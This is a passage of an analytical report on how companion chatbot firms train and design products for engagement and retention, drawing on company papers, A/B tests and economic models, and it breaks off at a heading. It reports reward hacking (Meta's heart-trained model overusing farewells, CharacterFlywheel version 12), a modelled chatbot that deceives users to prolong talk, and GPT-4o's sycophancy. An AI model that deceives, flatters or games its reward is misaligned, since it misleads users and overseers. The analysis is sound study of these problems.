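A right to move one's stored memories to another app would make leaving easier. Chen, Qin and Lin (2026), in *Beyond Provenance*, conclude from a theoretical model that no established firm will offer this voluntarily. The drawback they identify is that wider use of a person's memories exposes her more, so she has less reason to keep them accurate and up to date, and the supply of useful memories shrinks over time. The companion also might not be the same after the move, since its personality depends partly on the underlying model.

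Lock-in is easy to overstate. A person who uses only one companion may simply think it is the best, and the high churn on these apps suggests that most users leave before they have built up much history. Switching costs matter mainly for the minority who stay, although these users have the most to lose by leaving.

### When manipulation doesn't pay

Firms also have reasons for restraint, including the computing cost of long conversations on a flat subscription. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) notes that these subscribers would bankrupt an AI service without usage limits.

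Concern for its reputation may deter a firm from manipulating users. De Freitas and colleagues found that some manipulative farewells made people say they were more likely to quit. Whether this deters a firm depends on how much it expects to earn from the user later. Suppose a guilt appeal keeps a user chatting for ten more minutes and earns the firm 2 cents after costs. If the firm expects another $40 from her as a subscriber, the appeal loses money once it raises her chance of quitting by more than 0.02/40, or one in 2,000. If she is a free user worth another 40 cents in advertising, the threshold is one in 20.

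The threat of losing customers protects subscribers much better than it protects free users, who are most users. It is also weak when a firm urgently needs cash, or when users enjoy the attention and don't recognize it as a tactic.

### Models built for chatbots

A few recent models deal with chatbots directly. Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), in *Sweet Little Lies*, consider an emotional-support chatbot that gains whenever the user keeps talking. The chatbot knows whether she needs support, but she doesn't. She will talk only if she thinks the probability that she needs it is at least x, and before hearing from the chatbot she puts it at r, which is lower. The chatbot does best by always telling users who need support that they do, and by telling the same thing to a fraction of those who are fine:

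fraction misled = [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − x)/x]

With r = 0.3 and x = 0.5, the chatbot misleads 43% of the users who are fine, and 60% of all users keep talking. It would lose conversations if it lied less, and users would stop believing it if it lied more. Users hear fewer lies if they are more skeptical (a higher x) or have some independent sense of how they are. If that sense is right three times out of four, the fraction misled falls to 14%.

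Pahuja and colleagues find that the chatbot's lies don't lower the user's expected benefit in the basic model. In the example, it is 0.35 with or without the chatbot. This is because she knows exactly how often the chatbot lies and discounts its messages accordingly. If she believed every message, the chatbot would always tell her she needed support, and her expected benefit would fall to 0.15. Users of real products have no way of knowing how often a chatbot lies, so the result is a poor defense of those products.

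*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about advertising in AI systems that answer queries. It finds that the choice that maximizes revenue is also best for the firm and its users together, except when the revenue at stake is small. However, the model assumes that users' choices reveal what benefits them, which Kleinberg and colleagues dispute.

A firm whose chatbot flatters people may not be trying to retain them. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model a company that gains nothing from agreement and only wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best by shifting some answers toward what users already believe.

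Researchers have tested few of these predictions on companion apps. Some evidence on chatbots more generally suggests that people don't always choose what benefits them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people trusted flattering models more, which gives developers little reason to change them. In a three-week experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most participants chose the flattering chatbot, yet satisfaction with real-life social interaction fell. The evidence for self-control problems is mainly testimony, such as the accounts in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) of people who deleted their apps and still failed to quit. Nobody appears to have repeated Allcott and colleagues' experiment with users of companion apps.

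The most direct test of habit formation did not support the critics. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to use a companion chatbot and others to play word games. In a survey four weeks after the study ended, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group (22%) said they had used the chatbot again, while 40 of 65 in the word-game group (62%) said they had played again. Six of the 14 were still using the chatbot. Because the researchers chose who used the chatbot, the result is weak evidence about people who seek out a companion themselves.

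## Company experiments that train chatbots for longer use

Kleinberg and colleagues warned about firms that treat long sessions as a sign of satisfied users. Some chatbot companies describe doing almost exactly this in technical papers on how they build their models. Most of the evidence in these papers comes from A/B tests, live experiments in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares what they do.

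### Xiaoice and turns per session

A chatbot with no task to complete has no success rate, so Microsoft's engineers needed another way to judge Xiaoice. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges in one sitting. They described conversation as a series of decisions in which the chatbot picks a skill or a reply at each turn and receives a reward that depends on the user's response. The overall design aims to maximize expected CPS. In practice the team worked by trial and error and released nearly one new skill a week.

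The first version, in 2014, averaged 5 turns per session. By 2016 the average was 23, compared with 9 for conversations between people in the company's own study. The increase could come from better design or from changes in who was using the chatbot, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two.

The team knew that a reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can inflate CPS by making the user explain. The engineers therefore averaged CPS over one to six months, reasoning that few people return to a dull chatbot. They also kept skills that shorten conversations, such as weather reports, because they thought a useful companion would earn more trust. This approach discourages padding, but people who leave drop out of the average, so only the separate count of active users would reveal their departure. A chatbot that people find hard to stop using would also score well,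 even over six months.

*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier paper on the system, treats long sessions and a high number of conversation turns per session (CPS) as proof of the chatbot's value in users' daily lives. The longest session it lists lasted 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes. Zhou and colleagues also list this session among their records, then mention that they set a 30-minute timeout on sessions "for the sake of the user's health". They evidently thought conversations could run too long, even though longer ones always improved their metric.

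The paper also includes a long conversation as an example of Xiaoice's empathy. At the start, a user exhausted from waiting for a late train says good night. Xiaoice replies that it isn't sleepy yet, and the user admits to not being sleepy either, but Xiaoice's next message suggests going to bed.

### Chai's labels

Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, trained a model to predict engagement. It ultimately wanted to improve D30 retention, the share of users who return 30 days after joining, but measuring that takes a month and a separate group of users for each version of the chatbot. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for a signal of engagement that every conversation contains.

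Their simplest rule counts a chatbot's reply as engaging if the user sends at least K more messages after it. The last K replies of every conversation therefore get the label 0, and all earlier ones get the label 1. Nobody has to read the replies, which is why the company could label millions of them. It then trained a reward model, a model that scores chatbot replies, to estimate the probability of a 1:

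R(reply) = P(label = 1, given the reply and the recent conversation)

Chai used these scores for best-of-N selection. The chatbot drafts N replies (Chai usually used four), the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The chatbot's own model stays the same.

Here is how the rule would label an invented conversation of five replies with K = 2. The user has quarreled with her sister.

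| Reply | What the chatbot does | User messages that follow | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what happened | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Asks what she would like to happen now | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | Suggests that her sister may be upset too | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Helps her write an apology | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Wishes her luck and says good night | 0 | 0 |

Reply 4 gave her what she needed and reply 5 closed the conversation well, but the training data labels both as failures. The labels would be the same if she had left out of boredom after reply 5. Few messages follow a farewell, so a reward model trained this way will tend to give farewells low scores. If the chatbot drafts three good-nights and one more question about the sister, it will probably send the question. This prediction is an inference from the labeling rule, not a result from Chai's tests, which measured how much people used the app.

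A reward model trained on 24 million labeled replies lengthened conversations by about 50%, and each tenfold increase in training data added roughly 11 percentage points to the gain. The paper's abstract gives a maximum gain of 70%, but the largest individual results in the body are between 50% and 55%.

Most of those tests lasted about twelve hours. To measure retention, Irvine and colleagues followed groups of new users for thirty days and compared three reward models. One predicted whether the user would keep writing, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button to get a different one, and the third predicted whether both would happen.

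| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in D30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model, so a 30.3% rise would increase a D30 retention rate of, say, 8% to 10.4%.

In the table, the reward model that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back, which casts doubt on the abstract's claim that longer conversations translate into higher retention. A user who asks for a different reply has judged the first one bad, so a model that predicts those requests learns something about quality. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, avoiding bad replies makes each exchange worth more to the user. Selecting replies that keep the user talking may do that too, or it may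 only make the conversation harder to leave. Chai's results are mildly good news for users, because they suggest that a firm interested in retention gains more by avoiding bad replies than by prolonging conversations.

Chai stayed with four drafts because of computing costs and delay. Choosing among 16 drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6% but took four times as much computing, and an extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

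Training on length can also make a chatbot more controversial and less friendly. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), researchers at Meta trained chatbots on several signals taken from real conversations. Training on signals based on length produced more controversial and unfriendly messages, presumably because users respond to provocation, while training on users' sentiment or reactions produced fewer.

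### Training for hearts

Meta later tried training on user reactions at a much larger scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models for Meta AI, the company's general assistant, to write replies that users would react to with a heart emoji. Users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand.

The researchers chose hearts because there were enough of them to train on, their meaning was clear, and they predicted retention. A 10-percentage-point higher share of replies that a new user hearted on the first day went with 8% higher odds that the user would be active between days 8 and 14, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These figures don't show that reacting to replies causes people to return, since someone who already likes the assistant will probably do both. Still, the choice shows that a company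 could truthfully say it doesn't train for time spent while choosing its training signal partly because it predicts return visits.

Training combined the scores of three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety were always 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version 28% more. Hearts are so rare that the larger gain amounts to about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The smaller gain is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 19%. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, the uses closest to a companion chatbot.

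The helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, and the safety score fell by a similar amount in both. The paper's introduction describes getting more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop. Safety fell partly because people seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when the assistant is right to refuse.

The aggressive version also hacked its reward by saying goodbye more often. People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to receive a heart. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one, which overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one example, a heart-trained model answered a greeting by saying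 how nice it had been to chat and wishing the user a wonderful day. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Chai's labels count every farewell as a failure, while training on hearts encouraged unwanted farewells. Neither signal records whether the user was ready to stop. Han and colleagues limited the problem by lowering the weight on hearts, and suggested rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. Retention was one reason they chose hearts, but they did not report whether the extra hearts increased it.

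*Echo-N1* (2025), which describes the training of a companion model, calls reward models that output a single score "notoriously prone" to reward hacking. The model's developers used a reward model that draws on a language model's ability to reason about a reply.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

The fullest published account of training for engagement concerns the characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind these characters, eight of which Meta released after the public launch in July 2024. They define their goal as raising engagement breadth and depth:

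breadth = average, over all users in the test, of (days active / days in the test)

depth = total messages sent / number of users who sent at least one

lift = 100 × (new version's result / current version's result − 1)

In a hypothetical week-long test with four users, one writes every day and sends 90 messages, another writes on two days and sends 10, and two never write. Breadth, the average share of days on which users write, is (7/7 + 2/7 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 0.32. Depth, the number of messages per user who writes, is 100 / 2, or 50. If the second user stops writing, depth rises 80% to 90, while breadth falls to 0.25. A firm needs both measures because depth can rise when less active users leave, as may have happened with Character.AI's minutes per user.

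Neither quantity is something a model can learn from directly, since it emerges only after thousands of people have used the product for days. Meta approached it through a cycle that it repeated for each version:

1. Engineers collected conversations with the current model, filtered them for privacy and safety, and drew a varied sample.
2. Trained annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one.
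3. Meta trained reward models on those choices. It also trained smaller models to predict what users would do, such as whether they would write again within ten minutes.
4. Existing models drafted several replies to real prompts, and the new model learned to imitate the drafts with the highest scores.
5. Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model toward replies that earn higher rewards, pushed the new model further in the same direction.
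6. A seven-day A/B test compared the new version with the current one, usually on 10% of traffic each.

The table gives results for the eight versions released after launch. The last two columns show how often a reward model scored each new version's replies higher than the previous version's, on user prompts and on prompts from Meta's internal testing respectively.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Preferred on user prompts | Preferred on internal prompts |
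|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.52% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.73% | +1.38% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Version 14 had the largest gain in breadth and version 13 the largest in depth, with version 11 close behind. Six of the eight versions improved both measures according to Nie and colleagues' figures, although they write that seven did. Only four (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14) improved both by a statistically significant margin.

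Version 12 is a clear case of reward hacking. On user prompts, the reward model scored its replies as better 70.7% of the time, the highest of any version, yet real users sent fewer messages and were not active on more days. On internal prompts, the figure was only 43.7%. Meta concluded that training had pushed the model toward replies that the reward model scored unreliably. It now treats a wide gap between the user-prompt and internal-prompt figures as a warning, and aims to keep both below 65%. That limit is only a rough guide, since version 14 exceeded it on user prompts and was among the most successful versions.

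Meta discovered the failure because it could compare the reward model's scores with actual engagement. It had no similar way to check whether people wanted to keep writing for as long as they did, so a version that kept them writing longer than they wanted would have counted as an improvement in the test.

The engineers were more skeptical of other signals. They found several biases in the models that predicted users' reactions:

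- Users often skip the thumbs-up for a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model came to favor wordy answers over questions.
- Many thumbs-up come at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common.
- Reactions are more frequent in some activities than in others, so a model can score a reply by recognizing romantic role-play, for instance, without judging the reply's quality.
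- The mood of earlier messages affected the score of the latest one.

Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Meta used predicted reactions only to help rank drafts, not for reinforcement learning. Biases can also grow for reasons other than the reward model. When the engineers hid emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

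In version 9, users could ask a character for an image, which raised engagement breadth by 1.7%. In version 10, the character could also send unrequested images when the model predicted that one would enrich the conversation. Breadth rose by another 2.1%, which Nie and colleagues attribute mainly to the unrequested images, although the version included other improvements. Users may welcome these images even though they are a retention feature, and Meta kept only training examples in which several annotators agreed that an image suited the moment. The A/B test doesn't show whether people were glad to receive the images or only stayed longer because of them.

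Nie and colleagues describe the product as centered on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but they report no measure of users' well-being, such as whether people felt less lonely, slept worse, or later thought the time was well spent. Their measure of "positive sentiment" applies to the chatbot's replies, not to users' moods.

Some of the engagement probably came from a better product. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Between versions 13 and 14, the share of replies in the user's language rose from 62% to 83% for Hindi and from 58% to 92% for Spanish. Version 14 also had the largest gain in breadth, and part of that gain may have come from Hindi and Spanish speakers getting answers they could read comfortably, which hardly anyone would call manipulation.

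### Tuning Ash for next-day return

A company can also optimize for retention without retraining its model. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how Slingshot AI revised the system prompt of Ash, its mental-health support chatbot. A system prompt contains the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. Ash is more like a counselor than a fictional romantic partner, but people confide in it in much the same way.

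SAGE is a group of AI agents that analyze past conversations, form hypotheses about what is going wrong and write revised prompts. Clinical experts review the revisions. The company then tests one to three of them against the current prompt for about 48 hours. It adopts the revision with the best D1 retention if that revision beats the current prompt and passes checks for safety and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

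Slingshot ran eight of these cycles, one of which found no improvement. Multiplying the measured gains of the seven winners gives a total rise in D1 retention of 29.4%. This overstates the real gain because of the winner's curse: the company picked each winner for having the highest measured result, and the highest result is usually partly due to luck. If three new prompts were all exactly as good as the old one, and chance typically moved each result by 3 percentage points, the best of the three would appear about 2.5% better on average. Eight such cycles would appear to produce a total gain of more than 20%, even though nothing had improved.

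Zhu and colleagues corrected for this by pulling each winner's result toward 1.02%, the average effect they estimated from all 19 prompts they had tested:

adjusted gain = 1.02 + b × (measured gain − 1.02)

b = 1.88² / (1.88² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the result, which measures its noise, and 1.88 is the estimated spread of the prompts' true effects. A noisier result has a smaller b, so the formula discounts it more. In the eighth cycle the winner had a measured gain of 6.53% with a standard error of 3.07, so b is 0.27 and the adjusted gain is about 2.5%. Applying the correction to every cycle reduces the total from 29.4% to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Only two of the eight cycles produced convincing evidence on their own.

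Zhu and colleagues defend next-day return as a target for a mental-health service partly because the company can log it automatically, whereas clinical questionnaires burden users and many people stop answering them. They also cite research on Ash that found heavier users improved more on a standard depression questionnaire. The causation might run the other way, since people who are getting better may be more willing to continue. The measure also counts against the prompt when someone gets what she needs from one conversation and doesn't return the next day. The researchers acknowledge that they ultimately care about outcomes such as symptom change, which take too long to measure for every revision.

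Even so, the resulting prompt is the best evidence in any of these papers that a chatbot can be optimized for return visits without pressuring users. The published excerpts instruct Ash to let the user decide how deep a conversation goes and to give practical answers to practical questions. If a user asks to drop a subject, Ash must drop it without asking another probing question in the same message. A revision called "Honest over agreeable" won one of the two convincing cycles, with a measured gain of 5.1%.

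If the company had considered only retention, however, it might have made a different choice. In the fourth cycle, a revision that favored brief replies had an acceptable retention result, but 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% under the current prompt. The company's rule excluded the revision, but a companion app without such a rule would have had no reason to reject it.

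### What a live test can establish

A/B tests assign users to chatbot versions at random, so a clear difference in use between the groups is very likely due to the version. The companies' tests are therefore better evidence of whether a version changes use than any outside researcher's comparison of heavy and light users. They show that developers can cause people to write more messages and return more often by changing how a chatbot replies, without adding notifications or rewards.

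The tests provide much less evidence about how use develops over time. Meta's ran for a week and Slingshot's for two days, while Chai followed some users for a month. A new feature may attract people for a week because it is new, while the gradual change in users' standards that worries Kirk and colleagues could take months to appear. Adding up the results of short tests doesn't reliably show the long-run effect either, because each new version replaces the old one for everybody. Slingshot kept no group of users on the original prompt because its policy forbids leaving people on a prompt that it strongly believes is worse. That is a reasonable policy, but without such a group for comparison, Slingshot can't measure how eight rounds of optimization affected people over several months.

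Averages also don't show who is using the product more. If 100 users each sent 50 messages a week, Version 13's 19.4% lift in depth could mean that each now sends about 60. It could equally mean that 95 still send 50 and the other five now send 244 each. The second case would be much more worrying, because a few people with a self-control problem could account for the entire gain.

An A/B test can only compare outcomes the company chose to measure. The company could use the same random assignment to find out whether people were less lonely or wished they had stopped sooner by asking both groups. Asking whether they liked the chatbot isn't enough, as OpenAI discovered with ChatGPT in April 2025.

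OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users in a small A/B test before the launch seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive response from users.

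OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025, and began a full rollback on April 28. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Nothing in that statement or OpenAI's later account suggests that the company was trying to lengthen conversations. It had treated users' approval as a measure of quality, and it later conceded that its A/B tests lacked the signals to reveal the problem. It promised to block future launches over sycophantic behavior even when the A/B results look good.

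## Messages sent first, streaks and daily rewards

Companion apps send messages in the character's voice, count consecutive days of use and give rewards for opening the app. These features are meant to bring back people who have closed the app, which training a model to write more engaging replies does not do. Companies have published far less about these features than about model training. Help pages and developers' advice describe how the features work and what firms hope to gain from them, but include little about their effects.

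### Messages in the character's voice

Companion chatbots usually message first when the user has gone quiet. WaifuStack, a companion developer's blog, describes one system that writes to users who have been away for hours and another that follows up when someone stops replying mid-conversation. The developer wants the user to feel that "she was thinking about me", and warns that a generic "Hey, how are you?" is worse than silence because it looks automated. Both kinds of message are automated, but the one the developer prefers hides that a timer triggered it.

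Kim (2024), in *7 Ways AI-Native Companies Can Improve User Retention*, explains why a firm might prefer to send messages in the character's voice. Bryan Kim, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz who once led Snap's growth team, advises companies to consider a notification's "perceived sender". People may be annoyed by a holiday greeting from an app but welcome news from a friend. His example is the event app Partiful, which sends messages about parties the user has agreed to attend. A companion app can make a message from the company look like one from a friend. Kim's advice is evidence of what investors want from notifications, but it doesn't establish how well they work.

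Replika sends users messages that follow up on past conversations or ask how they are feeling. According to Replika's *How do I set up my app's notifications*, these messages arrive throughout the day once the user turns notifications on. The company tells users they can choose when to hear from their companion, but its instructions describe only an on/off switch, which leaves the timing to the app.

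Character.AI has also used email, which still arrives after someone silences the app on their phone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes a mother who found several emails from the company on the phone of her daughter, who was about to start sixth grade. The mother opened one with the subject line "Jump back in", clicked through to the app and found characters sending the girl sexual and threatening messages. Even a reminder that looks harmless can return a user to a harmful conversation.

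Some notifications apparently continue long after a user stops responding. Juliana Peralta died by suicide at 13, and her parents blame a Character.AI chatbot. Futurism reports that they told CBS News the app was still sending notifications to her phone two years after her death. It isn't clear from their account what triggered the notifications, but a limit on unanswered ones would have stopped them.

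Firms have a reason to limit the number of messages. Kim warns that people who receive too many will turn off all notifications, probably for good. To use invented numbers, suppose one message a day brings a user back on 5% of days, and there is a 1% chance each day that she switches notifications off. The app can expect 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 visits before it loses the ability to reach her. If a second daily message raises the figures to 8% and 2%, the expected number falls to 0.08 / 0.02 = 4. Yet the second message produces about 55% more visits in the first week, so a company running a seven-day A/B test would probably adopt it. A short test can therefore favor a schedule that annoys users and eventually reduces the firm's visits too.

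### Meta's follow-up messages

In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was training custom chatbots made with its AI Studio tool to message users unprompted. Meta was working with Alignerr, a data-labeling company that called the work Project Omni. According to Alignerr's guidelines, quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the aim was to "provide value for users and ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention". In one example, a movie-themed chatbot asks whether the user has discovered any new soundtracks and offers recommendations for a movie night.

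Meta limited these messages. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025), a character could write only to someone who had sent at least five messages in the previous 14 days. It could send one follow-up and had to stop if the user did not reply. heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* adds that the user had to have started the conversation. The follow-up also had to suit the character's personality, refer to earlier conversations and avoid controversial or emotional subjects unless the user had raised them. Human reviewers checked whether the messages were friendly, relevant and within the rules.

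The limit on ignored messages would prevent the kind of persistence that Peralta's parents describe. The other limits are weaker. Someone can send five messages in two minutes while trying out a character. The reported rules also set no limit across characters, so a person who had tried six might receive six follow-ups. The exception for emotional subjects covers what people tend to confide in a companion, so a character barred from raising grief with a stranger could still use a user's own bereavement as the reason for writing.

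Instagram already let users mute an AI's future messages from within the chat. Users have to do this after the messages have begun, whereas Replika's users turn notifications on first.

Meta confirmed the test, but SiliconANGLE noted at the time that it was unclear whether ordinary users were seeing the messages. The company has since reduced the role of the characters themselves. In January 2026, it paused teenagers' access to them worldwide (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). A Meta help page, *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, still listed the restriction in mid-2026. Meta had launched AI Studio as a place where anyone could create a character (Meta, 2024), but since an update on August 10, 2026, users can no longer create characters or edit existing ones. Existing characters and chats remain active. The update doesn't mention follow-up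 messages, so it is still unclear whether those characters send them.

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an agent that carries out tasks such as planning trips and booking tickets. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Users name it and message it as they would a person, in its own app or on WhatsApp (Hutchinson, *Meta launches Muse personal AI*, 2026). It is unclear whether Muse is the successor to Project Omni. A message from Muse about a trip would be easier to defend than a movie character's question about soundtracks, because the user asked Muse to plan the trip.

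### A live test of a chatbot that picks the topic

Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *PaRT*, describe a system for social chatbots that opens conversations once the user is in the app and changes the subject when interest fades. They tested it offline with data from iPET, a chatbot on the social platform RedNote.

The system keeps a profile of each user, drawn from earlier conversations and from answers to stock questions. It writes a personalized greeting in four steps:

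1. It picks an entry from the profile at random.
2. A language model turns the entry into a search query.
3. RedNote's search engine finds posts on the subject, and the model summarizes the top five.
4. A larger model uses the summary to write the greeting.

For example, if the profile records that a user has taken up hiking, the chatbot might start a conversation by mentioning a trail that people on RedNote are discussing.

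During the conversation, a model classifies the user as happy to keep chatting, asking for information (about a new film, for instance), or losing interest. If she asks for information, the system searches for it. If she seems to be losing interest, and so might be about to leave, the system looks for a new topic that fits her profile.

The company randomly divided users into two equal groups for seven days. Conversations averaged 296.88 seconds with a chatbot that waited for users to lead and 361.51 seconds with PaRT, an increase of 21.77%. Niu and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error. They say the system ran for more than 30 days, but the comparison covers only seven.

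PaRT added initiative, personal details and fresh information at once, so the live test can't show how much each contributed to the extra minute. In offline tests, a language model scored greetings from 0 to 3, and the average rose from 1.19 for ordinary greetings to 1.77 when the chatbot used the profile and 2.09 when it also used search results. For replies later in the conversation, the profile raised the score only from 1.79 to 1.88, while adding search raised it to 2.21. Knowing the user therefore seems to matter most for starting a conversation, and new information for continuing it. The scores are only a rough guide, since the model's agreement with human raters was moderate (a kappa of 0.43 to 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

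Time is also an awkward measure for this comparison because conversations could last longer without any additional exchanges. Informative replies may take longer to read, and searching and summarizing may take longer than answering directly. Niu and colleagues don't report the number of messages, whether users enjoyed the conversations more, or whether they came back more often. The experiment shows that a chatbot that leads can lengthen conversations, but it doesn't measure the effect of a notification that arrives while the user is doing something else, because PaRT's greeting appears when someone is already in the app.

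### Streaks, rewards and affection levels

A streak is the number of consecutive days someone has used an app. Replika gives users a reward each day they open it and a "special surprise" on the seventh consecutive day, after which the count starts again. Users also earn coins when they reach a new level, and subscribers receive gems, a second currency that anyone can buy. Users can spend both on clothes and furniture for the companion, or on changes to its appearance and personality. In its explanation of the system, Replika doesn't mention a way to switch off the daily reward, though users can ignore it.

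Character.AI users earn a currency called Charms through daily tasks and spend it on extra images or on skipping ads, according to Vodafone's guide for parents. The app therefore rewards regular use with a way to avoid its ads.

xAI's animated companions in Grok have an affection level, a score that rises as the user talks to the character and unlocks new behavior. It turns use of the product into apparent progress in a relationship. Silencing notifications doesn't remove this incentive, because the score works inside the conversation.

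Some apps outside this market do more to protect streaks. Google can alert people when a Play Store streak is about to break, though they can turn the alerts off, and it offers tokens that restore a missed day. Kim suggests charging small amounts to keep a streak alive after a few missed days, which would mean users pay a firm to avoid a loss that the firm itself set up.

Daily rewards don't have to penalize users for missing a day. Unity's *Daily rewards*, a guide for game developers, describes a calendar of increasingly valuable prizes in which a player who misses a day can claim the same prize the next day. The calendar's stated purpose is still to encourage players to return daily, but missing a day only delays the prizes.

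The difference between the two rules is small for people who use an app every day and enormous for everyone else. Suppose a user opens the app on any given day with probability p, regardless of what she did the day before. If the app counts only consecutive days, the average wait for the first seventh-day reward is

(1 − p⁷) / [(1 − p) × p⁷] days,

whereas on a calendar that allows gaps it is 7/p days.

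| How often she opens the app | Average wait, consecutive days required | Average wait, gaps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 7 days | 7 days |
| 9 days in 10 | 11 days | 8 days |
| 5 days in 7 | 33 days | 10 days |
| Every other day, on average | 254 days | 14 days |

A consecutive-day rule gives casual users almost nothing unless they change their behavior. Replika's version is milder than it could be because the count restarts after seven days, so a user never has more than six days of progress to lose. If a streak has no upper limit, a user can lose a year's progress.

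### How good is the psychology?

Designers usually explain these features with habit, loss aversion and variable rewards. Research supports all three ideas, but most of it concerns other behavior.

Habits form when people repeat an action in response to the same cue. In a 2010 study, Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked 96 volunteers to choose a healthy behavior and repeat it daily after a consistent cue, such as eating fruit with lunch. The behavior gradually became more automatic, and missing one opportunity made little difference. The study supports a check-in at a regular time chosen by the user. It gives less support to messages scattered through the day, which may prompt a visit but don't provide a stable cue. It also undermines the claim that a streak must return to zero to help people form a habit.

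Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. A person might care little about adding a seventh day to a streak but dislike losing the six she already has. In seven studies published in 2023, Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch found that people were more likely to continue an activity when a log showed an intact streak than when it showed a broken one, even if their actual past behavior was the same. The researchers also found that people treated keeping the streak as a goal in itself, which resembles the "pettiness" that Williams noticed in his own pursuit of likes. These are good experiments on streaks in general, but they didn't involve companion apps and don't show that loss aversion alone explains the effect. They also suggest that a broken streak can discourage people from using a firm's product, and Kim acknowledges that someone who breaks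 a streak may hesitate to start another.

The theory of variable rewards goes back to experiments in which B. F. Skinner and Charles Ferster rewarded pigeons after an unpredictable number of pecks, and the birds kept pecking at a high, steady rate. Daily rewards don't fit this pattern well, because opening Replika ten times in a day doesn't bring the seventh-day surprise any closer. They encourage one visit a day rather than constant checking. Proactive messages are more like the slot machine in Harris's essay, because the user doesn't know when the next affectionate message will come or what it will say. It is still a hypothesis that this leads companion users to check their phones compulsively.

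For companion apps, PaRT provides direct evidence only about initiative within a conversation. In the randomized trial that compared a companion chatbot with word games, few people in the chatbot group continued using it afterwards, so not everyone who is given a companion forms a habit of using it. No company appears to have published an experiment that adds or removes notifications, streaks or affection levels while leaving the rest of a companion app unchanged. Firms that run A/B tests could easily run one, and some probably have. Their continued use of these features suggests they expect a benefit, but Kim's article and Unity's guide show only that this expectation is widespread.

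### Who sets the schedule

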